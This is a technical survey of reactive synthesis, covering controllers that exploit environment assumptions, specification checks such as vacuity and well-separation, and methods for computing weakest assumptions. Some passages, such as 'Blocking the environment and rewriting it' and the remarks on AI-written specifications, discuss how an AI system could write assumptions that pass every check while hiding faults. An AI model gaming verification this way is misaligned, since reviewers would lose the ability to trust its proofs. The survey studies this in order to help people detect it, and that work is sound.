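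The new algorithm was slower in practice, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 in the 3 × 20 maze. It was also slower when blocking was impossible and the protection was unnecessary, taking 163 seconds instead of 37.

Ehlers and colleagues solved a very similar problem four years earlier, also as an extension of slugs. They call a controller cooperative if every finite run can continue in a way that satisfies all the assumptions, including the safety assumptions. Their algorithm first deletes any system move that would leave the environment without a legal move. It then requires a path from every waiting position towards the system's goal, and a path from every winning position to each of the environment's goals. The controller cycles through the environment's goals as well as its own, and gives the environment a chance to reach each one. It may still corner the obstacle for a while, but must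 eventually let it out.

On the 15 × 8 grid, checking that a solution exists took 0.7 seconds for an ordinary controller and 1.2 seconds for a cooperative one. On a random 32 × 32 maze, whose game has about two million positions, ordinary synthesis took 28 seconds and 205 MB of memory, and cooperative synthesis took 464 seconds and 590 MB.

Both repairs accept specifications that the role-swapping test would reject. The maze specification fails that test because the controlled robot can block the other one. Non-conflicting synthesis keeps the specification and finds a strategy in which the controlled robot does not block the other.

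These methods have limits. Majumdar and colleagues point out that theirs assumes a "maximally flexible" environment, one that can take any route the strategy leaves open. Suppose the other robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right, while the controlled robot stands in the passage waiting for it to go to the upper right. The model leaves out the battery, so in the model the other robot can still reach its goal, but in reality it is stuck.

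A non-conflicting strategy may also achieve nothing if the assumption fails for reasons unrelated to the strategy. If the other robot breaks down at the start and never leaves its corner, the robot with the designers' strategy waits in the lower right forever. It has not obstructed the other robot, and the run still satisfies the specification. Synthesis that tolerates broken assumptions addresses this separate problem.

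Sometimes no cooperative strategy exists, for example when the system cannot stop the environment from leaving itself without a legal move. Ehlers and colleagues suggest running an ordinary controller in such cases and switching to a cooperative one if the play reaches a position that allows it.

### Degrees of cooperation

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) treats cooperation as a matter of degree. One of its examples is a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to those the pilot applies. It guarantees low jitter on the assumption that the pilot's inputs are well behaved. But the pilot reacts to the aircraft's behavior, so the stabilizer could add forces that provoke the pilot into violating the assumption, and it would then no longer be required to keep the aircraft stable.

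Their classification is based on which of A, G and "if A then G" the system can enforce, and which it can at least keep possible at every moment. Combining these conditions gives 128 cases, but many are equivalent, leaving 14 distinct levels besides the trivial one, which has no requirements.

They illustrate the levels of correctness with an IT provider who promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, the customer will eventually get either a new computer or a repair with free printing supplies. The contract assumes that any traffic blockade on the road to the customer eventually clears. A provider who permanently blocks the road and does nothing else satisfies the contract at the lowest level, by violating this assumption. A provider who leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies satisfies it in the intended way. A provider who always delivers new computers but also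 blocks the road keeps the promise unconditionally, but makes the assumption impossible to meet. The last two levels can't be ranked, because one gives priority to the assumption and the other to the guarantee, so the designer has to choose between them.

The paper's synthesis method finds a controller at the highest achievable level, and the controller moves to a higher level if the environment's behaviour later makes one possible. The method works for general temporal-logic formulas, and its worst-case running time is doubly exponential, the same as for ordinary synthesis from such formulas. Ehlers and colleagues considered this too slow for robots, so they developed a faster method that handles only a single level and only GR(1) specifications.

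*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can "cheat" by standing next to a door forever so that the door cannot open. Methods exist to prevent this, but combining them in a straightforward way with tolerance of broken assumptions takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees. Krishna and colleagues instead compute a strategy in advance for each subset of the assumptions, and choose among these strategies at run time according to which assumptions the environment seems to be meeting.

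Conner and colleagues use slugs to generate supervisors for real robots, including a quadcopter flown indoors. In their specifications, the system chooses an action, such as moving or grasping, and the environment reports whether the action succeeded. With one encoding of the assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed, slugs classified specifications as realizable but returned strategies that could enter a loop from which the goal was unreachable.

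They responded by adding an auditor, a program that searches the finished strategy for such traps, as well as deadlocks and violations of the protocol between supervisor and robot. If the auditor confirms a fault, no controller is built. A clean audit does not prove that a strategy is non-conflicting. Conner and colleagues also mention work on "kind" controllers, which exploit breakable assumptions only when no controller can avoid it.

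### Blocking the environment and rewriting it

These programs search for a strategy that satisfies a formula, and optimization alone is enough to produce the parked robot. They have no model of their designers and nothing to gain from misleading them. Showing that a more capable system has no intent to deceive therefore does not rule out the same behaviour.

In all these cases, people wrote the assumptions, which were reasonable because robots do move on and doors do open. The program could make the assumptions false only through its moves in the game. Those moves left evidence in the strategy, where an auditor can find a trap, and anyone who watches a simulation can see that a robot has stopped.

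A program that also writes the assumption does not need to block the other robot. In the maze, it could replace the assumption about the other robot's goals with "the other robot never enters the passage". The controlled robot then drives back and forth between its two corners. This strategy is non-conflicting, because the other robot can always satisfy the new assumption by staying where it is. The specification also passes the role-swapping test, and an auditor would find no traps. In a simulation built from the same environment model, the robot would visit both of its goals repeatedly. The fault would appear only when the other robot drove into the passage in a real maze.

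## Checks for assumptions that are too strong, and how often they find faults

Reviewers can test an environment model before comparing it with the real world. Engineers developed several checks to catch honest mistakes in specifications, and tools for reactive synthesis now include them. The simplest detects contradictions, and others detect parts of the formula that make no difference or assumptions that the system could break.

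### Consistency

A consistency check searches for one run that satisfies all the assumptions at once. The earlier pair of assumptions, that braking is at least 4 m/s² and that it is at most 3 m/s², fails the check because no run satisfies both.

Suppose the second assumption now applies only to wet floors, where braking is at most 3 m/s². The pair then passes the consistency check, because a dry rubber floor satisfies both assumptions. But together they imply that the floor is never wet, although nobody wrote that down.

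The check also ignores which side controls which signal. The assumptions in the request-and-grant example are consistent because they hold in a run where the system grants every request. In effect, the check lets the system and the environment cooperate to satisfy the assumptions, but the system that never grants anything does not cooperate.

### Vacuity detection

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM studied formulas that a hardware design satisfies for the wrong reason. By their definition, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it can be replaced with anything and the formula still holds. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the method to a richer temporal logic.

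If a part occurs only once in the formula, it is enough to test replacing it with either "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds after that replacement, it would hold after any other.

Consider the requirement that every request is eventually granted:

always (request → eventually grant)

Suppose the environment model contains no requests, perhaps because someone added an assumption that excludes them. The formula always (request → eventually grant) then holds whatever the system does. To test for vacuity, we replace "eventually grant" with "false", the hardest replacement to satisfy. The new formula, always (request → false), means that no request ever arrives. This is true in the model, so the verdict has not changed, and the pass is vacuous.

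If requests do arrive and the system answers them, the altered formula fails in any run that contains a request. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness because it shows an engineer a request followed by a grant. The other test replaces "request" with "true", which makes the formula hardest to satisfy. The result, "always eventually grant", fails in a run where requests stop, if the system grants only on request. Both parts of the original formula therefore affect the result, so the pass is not vacuous.

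A vacuous pass does not always mean the system is faulty. A system that grants at every step serves every request, but the check flags it because it also satisfies "always eventually grant". An engineer has to look at each flagged formula and decide whether it points to a fault.

One can apply the same test to the whole conditional "if A then G" by replacing G with "false". The new formula means that A fails, so if it holds in every run of the finished system, the system never had to meet the guarantee. This test catches the system that never grants and the robot that parks in the maze. (A related test for AI-written theorems replaces the conclusion with an opaque statement.) But a system still passes this test if it does its job in one run and breaks the assumption in all the others, because A holds in that one run.

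So far, the test has required a system as well as a formula. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines vacuity for the specification alone, which is useful when engineers write the specification before the system exists. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) apply this idea to GR(1) by looking for redundant elements, which can be removed without changing the specification's meaning. The basic test replaces an element with its negation and searches for a run that satisfies the result. If there is none, the rest of the specification already implies the element.

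This can reveal the problem with the wet floor. Suppose the specification also guarantees that the robot halves its speed on wet floors. A search for a run in which the robot drives at full speed on a wet floor finds none, because the two braking assumptions rule out wet floors, so the guarantee is redundant. Maoz and Shalom's tool also computes a vacuity core, which identifies the cause, here the two braking assumptions.

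Vacuity detection catches an assumption that removes every case in which some part of the formula matters, but it misses one that removes only the cases in which the system fails. In the AutoSOUP example, the assumption `count < 10` hides a write past the end of an array. The loop still runs for smaller counts and the verifier checks the writes it makes, so the pass is not vacuous.

### Environment realizability

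An assumption is environment realizable if it passes the role-swapping test described earlier. This test treats the system as an opponent, whereas the consistency check lets the system help satisfy the assumption.

Aminof and colleagues give an example from robot planning. The assumption that a robot moving from Room 1 will next be in Room 1 or Room 4 passes the test, because the environment determines where the robot ends up. The assumption that the robot will eventually perform a certain action fails, because the robot may decide not to.

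If an assumption A fails the test, the environment has no strategy that enforces A, and the system has a strategy that makes A false against every environment. This follows from Donald Martin's 1975 theorem that one of the two players in such a game always has a winning strategy. The system's strategy satisfies "if A then G" for every possible G, including guarantees that are impossible to meet.

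For full linear temporal logic, the test is 2EXPTIME-complete, which makes precise the doubly exponential running time mentioned earlier. Problems in 2EXPTIME can take time proportional to 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in that class, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case. For the simplest such function, 2^(2^n), increasing n from 5 to 6 raises the value from about 4.3 billion to about 1.8 × 10^19.

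Much of the computation goes into translating the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and determines whether it satisfies the formula. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. If the author supplies the assumption as such an automaton, the test takes time polynomial in the automaton's size but exponential in the number of "colours" it uses to classify infinite runs.

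### Well-separation and its cores

The well-separation check for GR(1) is stricter and usually takes much less computation. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) credits the idea to Klein and Pnueli, who proposed running the synthesis game with a modified specification.

The modification that Conner and colleagues describe keeps the assumptions but removes the system's initial conditions and safety guarantees, so that the system can make any move. It also replaces the system's liveness guarantee with "false". The system cannot make "false" true infinitely often, as the guarantee would require, so it can win only by making the environment violate an assumption. If the system can win from at least one position that the environment can reach by legal moves, the specification is not well-separated. The check therefore needs only an ordinary GR(1) computation.

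The check covers every reachable position, so it rejects the earlier assumption "if a person steps in front, the robot moves". The environment may legally send a person in front of the robot, and the robot can then break the assumption by standing still. The assumption is still environment realizable, because the environment can satisfy it by never sending a person in front of the robot.

Conner and colleagues' implementation reports whether the system can break the assumptions no matter what the environment does first, or only after the game reaches a later position. It also reports whether the broken assumption is an initial condition, a safety property or a liveness property.

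The tool can then look for a core, a minimal set of assumptions that is still not well-separated. It removes assumptions and repeats the check until removing any more would make the problem disappear. The Software Modeling Lab at Tel Aviv University, in its *Spectra Language & Spectra Tools User Guide* (2023), gives an example for Spectra, a specification language based on GR(1). A forklift's environment model has five assumptions:

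- The forklift is at a station infinitely often.
- If the motor is stopped, the station sensor keeps its value at the next step.
- If the forklift is lifting, the cargo sensor is off at the next step.
- If it is dropping cargo, the cargo sensor is on at the next step.
- If it is backing up, the cargo sensor is off at the next step.

The first two assumptions form a core. The forklift can drive away from a station and stop its motor forever. The station sensor then can't change, so the forklift is never at a station again and the first assumption fails. Each assumption seems reasonable when read alone, so the core helps a reviewer who would otherwise have to compare all five.

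One repair is to weaken the first assumption to "infinitely often, the forklift is at a station or its motor is stopped", so that a forklift can park forever without violating it. But the specification is still not well-separated, because the forklift can back up and drop cargo in the same step. The last two assumptions then require the cargo sensor to be both on and off at the next step. A core is only one set of conflicting assumptions, and there may be others, so the author has to repeat the check after each repair.

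A specification that fails the check can still produce a good controller, because the controller may not break an assumption even when it could. Conner and colleagues treat a failed check as a diagnosis and run synthesis anyway, relying on their auditor to inspect the finished strategy.

Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, show how to synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when the specification allows them to. They also developed heuristics that detect specifications that allow this faster, and report that both methods were effective on benchmarks from the literature.

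### How often the checks find faults

The best-known figure comes from Beer and colleagues at IBM, who reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, before engineers had corrected the formulas. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. The figure summarizes their experience with IBM hardware projects in the 1990s.

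Few reactive synthesis specifications are available to study. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) notes that the developers of synthesis algorithms wrote most of the available GR(1) specifications. Its own evaluation uses SYNTECH15, a collection of 78 specifications that third-year computer science students wrote in a semester-long project class where they built Lego robots, including a self-parking car and a machine that sorts bricks by colour. The collection includes many versions of the same specifications, so one team's misunderstanding can appear many times.

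Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications, drawing on this collection, and describe failures of well-separation as "a common problem". They report that their tools identified the failures and their causes efficiently. Maoz and Shalom found that redundant elements were common in benchmark specifications, and that removing them could make synthesis much faster. A redundant element may only repeat another line, so it is not necessarily a sign that an assumption is too strong.

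Experts make these mistakes too, as in an early specification by two of Spectra's developers that the forklift case study describes. They assumed that the station sensor does not change while the forklift is stopped, and that a forklift moving forward eventually leaves the station. The synthesized controller sometimes drove the forklift forward for one step and then, because it was still at the station, stopped it forever. The forklift could then never leave, which made the second assumption false. According to the case study, an automatic check for such problems would have helped.

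Ma'ayan and Maoz, in *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), looked more closely at how people write these specifications. They followed 20 undergraduates at Tel Aviv University, who worked in pairs, through a 13-week course. The students used Spectra to specify simple robots, patrolling robots, a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. They produced 599 versions of 88 specifications, which Ma'ayan and Maoz analysed together with 2,809 messages from the teams' chat channels.

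About 12% of the specifications were unrealizable, and the teams discussed this problem constantly. Failures of well-separation were less common, but six of the ten teams mentioned them. They were also harder to notice, because the synthesizer still returns a controller. One team reported that its specification was realizable, but the controller met none of the guarantees when they ran it. That result first led the team to suspect, correctly, that the specification was not well-separated.

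Another team assumed that an engine fault disappears in the same step that the robot reaches its starting point. In Spectra, the environment chooses whether there is a fault before the robot moves, so its choice can't depend on whether the robot is about to arrive. The robot could therefore break the assumption by reaching the starting point while the fault was still present. The students found the mistake by rereading their simulator's code and changed the assumption so that the fault disappears one step later.

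The tools were less helpful for large specifications. One team received a strategy of more than 150 states showing how the system could break the assumptions, and found it "quite impossible to follow". Another team reported that each check took at least half an hour, so it began to rely on the checks less. Faster detection, as in Gorenstein and colleagues' heuristics, would shorten the wait but wouldn't make the strategies easier to interpret.

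The study also shows how restrictions on the environment can accumulate without any intent to cheat. One team's traffic-light specification was unrealizable because cars might never get to drive if there was always fog. The students added the assumption that there is infinitely often no fog. The specification was still unrealizable because of roadworks, so they added a similar assumption about roadworks. The next check found a problem with fog and roadworks in combination. Each assumption was a reasonable response to the tool's output, but the students added it because a check had failed, not because they had learned anything new about the weather or the roads.

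Ma’ayan and Maoz suggest a similar procedure as one option, in which the author adds a few guarantees, then adds assumptions until the specification is realizable again, and repeats. They also suggest the opposite order, in which the author writes all the assumptions and checks well-separation before adding any guarantees. The second order gives the author less opportunity to fit the environment to the proof.

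All the participants found bugs in specifications that they had believed to be correct and that had passed both checks, for realizability and well-separation. In one case, a team had written several requirements for a "freeze mode" as assumptions when they should have been guarantees. This made the environment responsible for something the system was supposed to do. The specification was still realizable and well-separated, so neither check revealed the error.

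It is hard to say how far these findings apply elsewhere. Ma’ayan and Maoz argue that their students are representative of professional software engineers without training in formal methods, and more than half already had student jobs in industry. But they all came from one university and used one tool, and the course deliberately did not explain how synthesis works. Experienced verification engineers might make fewer mistakes, or different ones.

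The figures are an even weaker guide to specifications written by AI systems. The engineers and students wanted working chips and robots, and the students learned of many faults by watching their controllers run. A system optimized only to get a specification accepted may never get this feedback. If acceptance also requires passing the checks, the system will tend to remove the faults the checks detect, and any others will go unnoticed. A low failure rate would then be poor evidence that the assumptions are true.

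### The braking robot

The original braking robot, which must stop within 1 m when it detects an obstacle, passes all four checks even though its specification assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² on a floor that allows only 1.5 m/s².

The assumption is consistent, because a rubber floor that allows 5 m/s² satisfies it.

The proof is not vacuous either. If we replace "stops within 1 m" with "false", the requirement becomes that the robot never detects an obstacle, which is false in the model because obstacles appear there. If we replace "detects an obstacle" with "true", the robot has to keep stopping even when the way is clear, which it does not do. The assumption isn't redundant, because without it the model would include slippery floors on which the robot fails to stop in time.

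The assumption is also environment realizable, because the floor can provide 5 m/s² at every step whatever the robot does.

The floor can use the same strategy from every position the game can reach, so the robot loses from every position in the modified game, where it can win only by making the floor violate its assumption. The specification is therefore well-separated and there is no core to report, but the robot still hits the obstacle on the real floor.

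## Computing an assumption that is just strong enough

The braking robot's assumption is too strong, and none of the four checks detects this. An assumption that is too weak is easier to detect, because verification or synthesis fails. If the system already exists, the verifier returns a run in which the assumption holds and the guarantee does not. In synthesis, the specification is unrealizable and the environment has a counterstrategy.

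One can therefore start with few assumptions and add only enough to make the check pass. Several research groups have automated this, mainly to help designers whose specifications are unrealizable. A reviewer could also use their algorithms to compute an assumption and compare it with the one that came with a proof.

### Five assumptions about one signal

The hardware example from Chatterjee and colleagues has many possible repairs. The system must answer each request with a later grant, but it cannot grant in the step after a cancel or another grant. The environment therefore wins by sending a request and cancelling at every step.

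A repair has to require some pauses, meaning steps at which "cancel" is low. At each step, the system sets its output before it sees the inputs.

| Assumption | Formula | Can a system succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is a pause | always ¬cancel | yes |
| There are infinitely many pauses | always eventually ¬cancel | yes |
| A pause follows each request | always (request → next eventually ¬cancel) | yes |
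| A pause accompanies or follows each request | always (request → eventually ¬cancel) | no |
| A pause or a grant follows each request | always (request → next eventually (¬cancel ∨ grant)) | yes |

Assuming infinitely many pauses is stronger than necessary because it requires pauses even if nobody ever sends a request. Assuming a pause after each request avoids this, but the assumption is too weak if the pause can coincide with the request.

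To see why, suppose the environment sends a request at step 0 with "cancel" low, which already satisfies the assumption for that request. If the system grants at step 1, the environment sends a second request at step 1, again with "cancel" low, and then cancels at every step from step 2 on. The system cannot grant at step 2 because it has just granted, and the cancels prevent any later grant, so the second request goes unanswered. If the system does not grant at step 1, the environment cancels at every step from step 1 on, and the first request goes unanswered.

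"A pause or a grant follows each request" gives the environment more freedom, because it may cancel forever once the system has answered every request. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this assumption as weaker than "a pause accompanies or follows each request". This seems to be a slip for "a pause follows each request", because two runs show that neither of the assumptions they compare implies the other:

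- The environment sends one request at step 0 with "cancel" low, then cancels forever, and the system never grants. A pause accompanies the request, but neither a pause nor a grant follows it.
- The environment sends one request at step 0 and cancels at every step, including step 0, and the system grants at step 1. A grant follows the request, but there is never a pause.

By anti-monotonicity, the claim would also make "a pause accompanies or follows each request" sufficient, which it is not.

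### Finding assumptions in the game graph

Chatterjee and colleagues use a two-step algorithm to compute an assumption from a graph of the synthesis game. The graph's nodes are positions in the game, and its edges are moves.

The first step produces a safety assumption. The algorithm finds every position from which the two players could meet the guarantee by cooperating. It then forbids each environment move that leads out of this set, because after such a move the players could not meet the guarantee even by cooperating.

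The second step produces a liveness assumption, since the environment may still be able to put something off forever. The algorithm treats certain environment moves as fair, which means that if the play returns infinitely often to a position where such a move is available, the environment makes that move infinitely often. The algorithm starts by treating all environment moves as fair, then stops treating them as fair one at a time, as long as the system can still win. To test whether the system can win, it replaces the fair moves with random choices, because a random choice repeated forever takes every option infinitely often with probability 1.

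The result is only locally minimal. Removing anything from the final list would leave it insufficient, but a different, shorter list might be enough. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some list of at most k fair moves is enough, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

For the cancel example, the algorithm produces an assumption weaker than "infinitely many pauses" but incomparable with the two sufficient assumptions that mention requests. Chatterjee and colleagues could not write it as a temporal-logic formula, so they present it as an automaton. A reviewer would have to work out how the automaton restricts cancel signals before checking whether the assumption is true.

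Anand and colleagues look for assumptions with three properties:

- Sufficient: the system can win from every position where cooperation could succeed.
- Implementable: the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.
- Permissive: the assumption excludes no run in which the guarantee holds.

They added permissiveness for distributed design, where teams build several components in parallel. An assumption that rules out a harmless behaviour of another component may rule out the only behaviour that component can implement.

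Their algorithm builds assumptions from three templates. A safety template forbids certain environment moves, and a co-liveness template allows certain moves only finitely often. A live group is a set of moves, and its template requires the environment to keep making at least one of them if the play keeps returning to positions where they start. Suppose two moves both lead to the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues' method can only require the environment to make a particular move infinitely often, whereas a live group lets it choose between the two. For the most general games, the algorithm also makes live groups apply only if the play keeps visiting certain positions.

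For a game with n positions, the running time grows no faster than n⁴. Anand and colleagues' problem is easier than Chatterjee and colleagues' because it does not require finding the smallest set of restrictions.

They tested their tool, SImPA, on 230 games from the benchmarks of a reactive synthesis competition. They compared it with their own re-implementation of GIST, an earlier tool by Chatterjee and colleagues that was no longer available. Each run had a one-hour limit.

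| | SImPA | GIST (re-implemented) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Games that reached the time limit | 0 | 59 |
| Games with no sufficient assumption found | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. GIST sometimes failed to find an assumption because some games need an environment that makes a certain move only finitely often, and fair moves cannot express this.

Anand and colleagues also applied SImPA to a standard example in which an arbiter shares a resource between two clients. Researchers usually assume that a waiting client never withdraws its request and that a client holding the resource eventually releases it. SImPA computed a similar but less restrictive assumption. If one client keeps waiting while the other holds the resource, the holder must eventually release it while the first client is still waiting. Until then, the clients may do other things. The usual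 assumption is therefore stronger than necessary, though this would be hard to tell by reading it.

### Why there may be no weakest assumption

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that some specifications have no unique weakest assumption. Their example resembles a hotel porter who must choose the front or back door and stay there until a guest arrives at that door. If we assume a guest will come to the front door, the porter can wait there, and likewise for the back door. A single weakest assumption would have to permit everything that either of these assumptions permits, so it could guarantee only that a guest will come to one of the doors. This is too weak, because the porter has to choose first and the guest may come to the other door.

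A logically weaker assumption can also be less useful. In another of their examples, a device must send a pulse one step after each input and must never send two in a row. The natural assumption is that inputs never arrive at two consecutive steps. A weaker assumption permits consecutive inputs in any run where the device ever sends a pulse without a preceding input. This assumption is still sufficient, but only if the device never sends such a pulse, so it restricts the system instead of the environment.

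Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, calls a sufficient assumption optimal if no other sufficient assumption permits strictly more environment behavior. He proves that a specification can have infinitely many optimal assumptions. In his example, the system can wait as long as it likes before acting, and the environment may then respond harmfully. A system that acts after exactly n steps needs to assume only that the environment does not respond harmfully to an action taken after exactly n steps. Each n gives a different optimal assumption. Each assumption is logically as weak as possible, but it is tailored to the timing of one particular system.

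Brenguier also gave a counterexample to Chatterjee and colleagues' claim that the smallest set of forbidden moves for a given starting position is unique. In it, the system picks one of two outputs and the environment must answer with the matching input. Forbidding the wrong answer to one output is enough, because the system can then pick that output. This works for either output, so there are two smallest sets. The two-step algorithm forbids both wrong answers, which is more than the system needs from the starting position.

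A reviewer who has only the specification may have to choose among many weakest assumptions, but once the system is fixed there is only one. Brenguier shows that it permits every run that meets the guarantee and every run that the system's strategy never produces.

### Learning an assumption for a finished component

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) presents an automated search for an assumption for a software component with finitely many states. The search uses L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from test results. Some tests check whether the component is safe on one sequence of actions, and others check whether a complete candidate assumption is suitable.

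Suppose the component, M1, is a buffer with room for one item. The surrounding program, M2, can put an item in or take one out, and taking from an empty buffer does nothing. The guarantee is that the buffer never overflows. Learning could proceed as follows:

1. L* tests "put" and "take" separately. Both are safe, so the first candidate permits every sequence.
2. The verifier checks the buffer under this candidate and finds that "put, put" causes an overflow, so the candidate is too weak.
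3. L* tests what happens when another "put" follows various short sequences. It causes an overflow after "put" but not after "take" or "put, take". The second candidate therefore requires a "take" between any two "puts".
4. The verifier confirms that the buffer never overflows under the second candidate. This is premise 1 of the assume-guarantee rule.
5. The verifier checks whether M2 ever produces a sequence that the candidate excludes. If it does not, premise 2 holds too and the whole system is safe.

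If M2 produces an excluded sequence in step 5, the tool runs that sequence on the buffer. An overflow means the system has a real bug. Otherwise, the candidate assumption was too strong, so L* adds the sequence to those the assumption must permit and begins another round.

In this example, the second candidate is the weakest assumption. In general, the loop can stop before it reaches the weakest one, because any assumption that satisfies both premises is enough. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) describe an extension that also learns which actions the assumption needs to include.

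Step 5 prevents the cheat. Excluding "put, put" makes the buffer pass its own check, but if the surrounding program does put two items in a row, the loop reports the bug instead of a proof.

### Removing the behaviour that defeats the system

Tools that repair unrealizable specifications have no M2 to check, so they leave out step 5. They compute a counterstrategy and add an assumption that excludes it. In one such method, published by Li and colleagues in 2011, the user supplies templates for possible assumptions. Alur, Moarref and Topcu's *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* derives the templates from the counterstrategy, so the user only selects the signals that the assumptions may mention.

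Their tool looks for statements that are true in every run of the counterstrategy, such as "eventually the environment sends a clear signal". Negating such a statement gives a candidate assumption, here "the environment never sends a clear signal", that excludes the whole counterstrategy. The tool discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, adds one of the rest, and tests whether the specification is now realizable. If it is not, the tool computes a new counterstrategy and repeats these steps, up to a depth that the user sets.

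One of their examples resembles the cancel example, with "clear" in place of "cancel" and an additional signal that marks a grant as valid. The system must issue a valid grant infinitely often, but no grant is valid while "clear" is on. The first counterstrategy keeps "request" and "clear" on forever. Assuming that "request" is off infinitely often excludes it, but a second counterstrategy keeps "clear" on while varying the requests. The tool eventually suggests several repairs, including this pair of assumptions:

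- "Request" and "clear" are never on together.
- "Clear" is never on when "request" is off.

Either assumption might look reasonable by itself, but together they mean that "clear" is never on. Another suggested pair allows "clear" only at the first step. A third suggestion still lets the environment send "clear" during a request that has lasted more than one step. Alur and colleagues warn that the first two suggestions "may not conform to the design intent", but all three make the specification realizable, so the tool has no basis for ranking the third above the others.

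They also tested the method on a specification for a bus, a channel that several devices on a chip share. They deleted the assumption that the receiving device is ready infinitely often, which made the specification unrealizable. The tool's suggested repairs included the deleted assumption, but also assumptions that together imply that one of the devices never requests the bus after the first step. Someone who understands the purpose of a bus would reject the latter, since a device that never uses the bus need not be connected to it.

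A third case concerns a lift that may move up only if someone has pressed a button. The designer adds the guarantee that the lift visits every floor infinitely often, which the lift cannot meet if no one ever presses a button. One of the tool's two suggested assumptions is that someone presses a button infinitely often, and Alur and colleagues consider it the more reasonable of the two. That assumption is false in an empty building, where the designer would have to let the lift move without a request or drop the new guarantee.

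In *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, Cavezza and Alrajeh criticize earlier methods for making the user guess which signals matter, which often leads to needless restrictions. Their method first finds a small set of guarantees that the counterstrategy violates. It then computes a formula that explains the conflict between the counterstrategy and those guarantees, and negates this formula to obtain new assumptions. They report that their method produces weaker assumptions than earlier methods and solves some cases that those methods could not. It targets the assumptions better, but still derives them from the specification alone.

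All of these methods add just the assumption needed to exclude the behaviour that defeats the system. This is a repair if someone checks the assumption against the real environment. Otherwise it is the cheat that this kind of verification has to prevent, because the model now excludes harmful behaviour that can still happen in the world. The computation is the same either way, so an AI agent instructed to make a specification pass could run the same loop, using each counterstrategy to choose what to exclude next.

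The counterstrategies also help a reviewer. Each one describes a specific way the environment could keep the system from meeting its specification, such as nobody pressing a lift's buttons. Judging whether this could happen is usually easier than judging a temporal formula.

### Putting a number on weakness

A tool that suggests several assumptions needs a way to rank them. Implication often cannot rank two assumptions, because neither implies the other. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György) therefore assigns each assumption a pair of numbers.

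The first number measures how quickly the number of permitted finite runs grows with their length. It is a version of the Hausdorff dimension, which mathematicians use to measure the size of fractals. Suppose there are three on/off signals, a, b and c, so each step has eight possible combinations. "Always a and b" permits two of them and scores log₈ 2 = 1/3. "Always c" permits four and scores log₈ 4 = 2/3. Neither assumption implies the other, but "always c" has the higher score, which means it is less restrictive.

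The first number cannot distinguish between assumptions of the form "infinitely often", since these exclude no finite run. The second number therefore measures how many runs such an assumption excludes. If two assumptions have the same first number, the one with the lower second number counts as weaker. Cavezza and colleagues scored several additional assumptions for a lift with three floors, listed here from weakest to strongest:

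| Added assumption | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Some button is on infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5 |
| Button 2 or 3 is on infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| Button 1 is on infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.695 |
| If all buttons are off, one is on at the next step | 0.7746 | 0 |

Neither the assumption about button 1 nor the one about buttons 2 and 3 implies the other, so implication cannot rank them, but the measure can. For a bus with two master devices, the measure ranked 88.9% of the pairs of suggested repairs, and implication ranked 63.9%. With four masters, the measure ranked 79.4% and implication ranked 69.1%.

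The measure sometimes cannot distinguish assumptions of different strength. "The lift is always stopped" is stronger than "once the lift stops, it stays stopped", but both score 0. With only the "stopped" signal in the model, the first permits one run of each length n and the second permits n + 1, which grows too slowly to affect the score.

The measure also ignores how important the excluded behaviour is. In a version of the lift with an alarm, "nobody ever presses button 1" scores 0.3694 and "the alarm never goes off" scores 0.3746, so the alarm assumption counts as weaker. Cavezza and colleagues find this intuitive, because the alarm only stops the lift, whereas excluding button 1 removes much of the lift's normal operation. A safety reviewer, though, would probably worry more about a proof that leaves out every emergency.

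### Comparing a submitted assumption with a computed one

Suppose the braking robot's proof assumes at least 4 m/s² of braking. A reviewer can set this assumption aside and compute the weakest one that still proves the same guarantee for the same robot, which is at least 2 m/s² if we ignore the reaction delay.

| Floor allows | Submitted: at least 4 m/s² | Computed: at least 2 m/s² | Does the robot stop within 1 m? |
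|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | true | true | yes, in 0.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | false | true | yes, in 0.67 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | false | false | no, it needs 1.33 m |

The last two columns agree on every floor, by the definition of the weakest assumption for a finished system. Whoever writes the proof can no longer gain anything by strengthening the submitted assumption, because the computed one depends only on the robot and the guarantee. With the computed assumption, the proof also covers the 3 m/s² floor, where the robot is safe but the submitted assumption is false.

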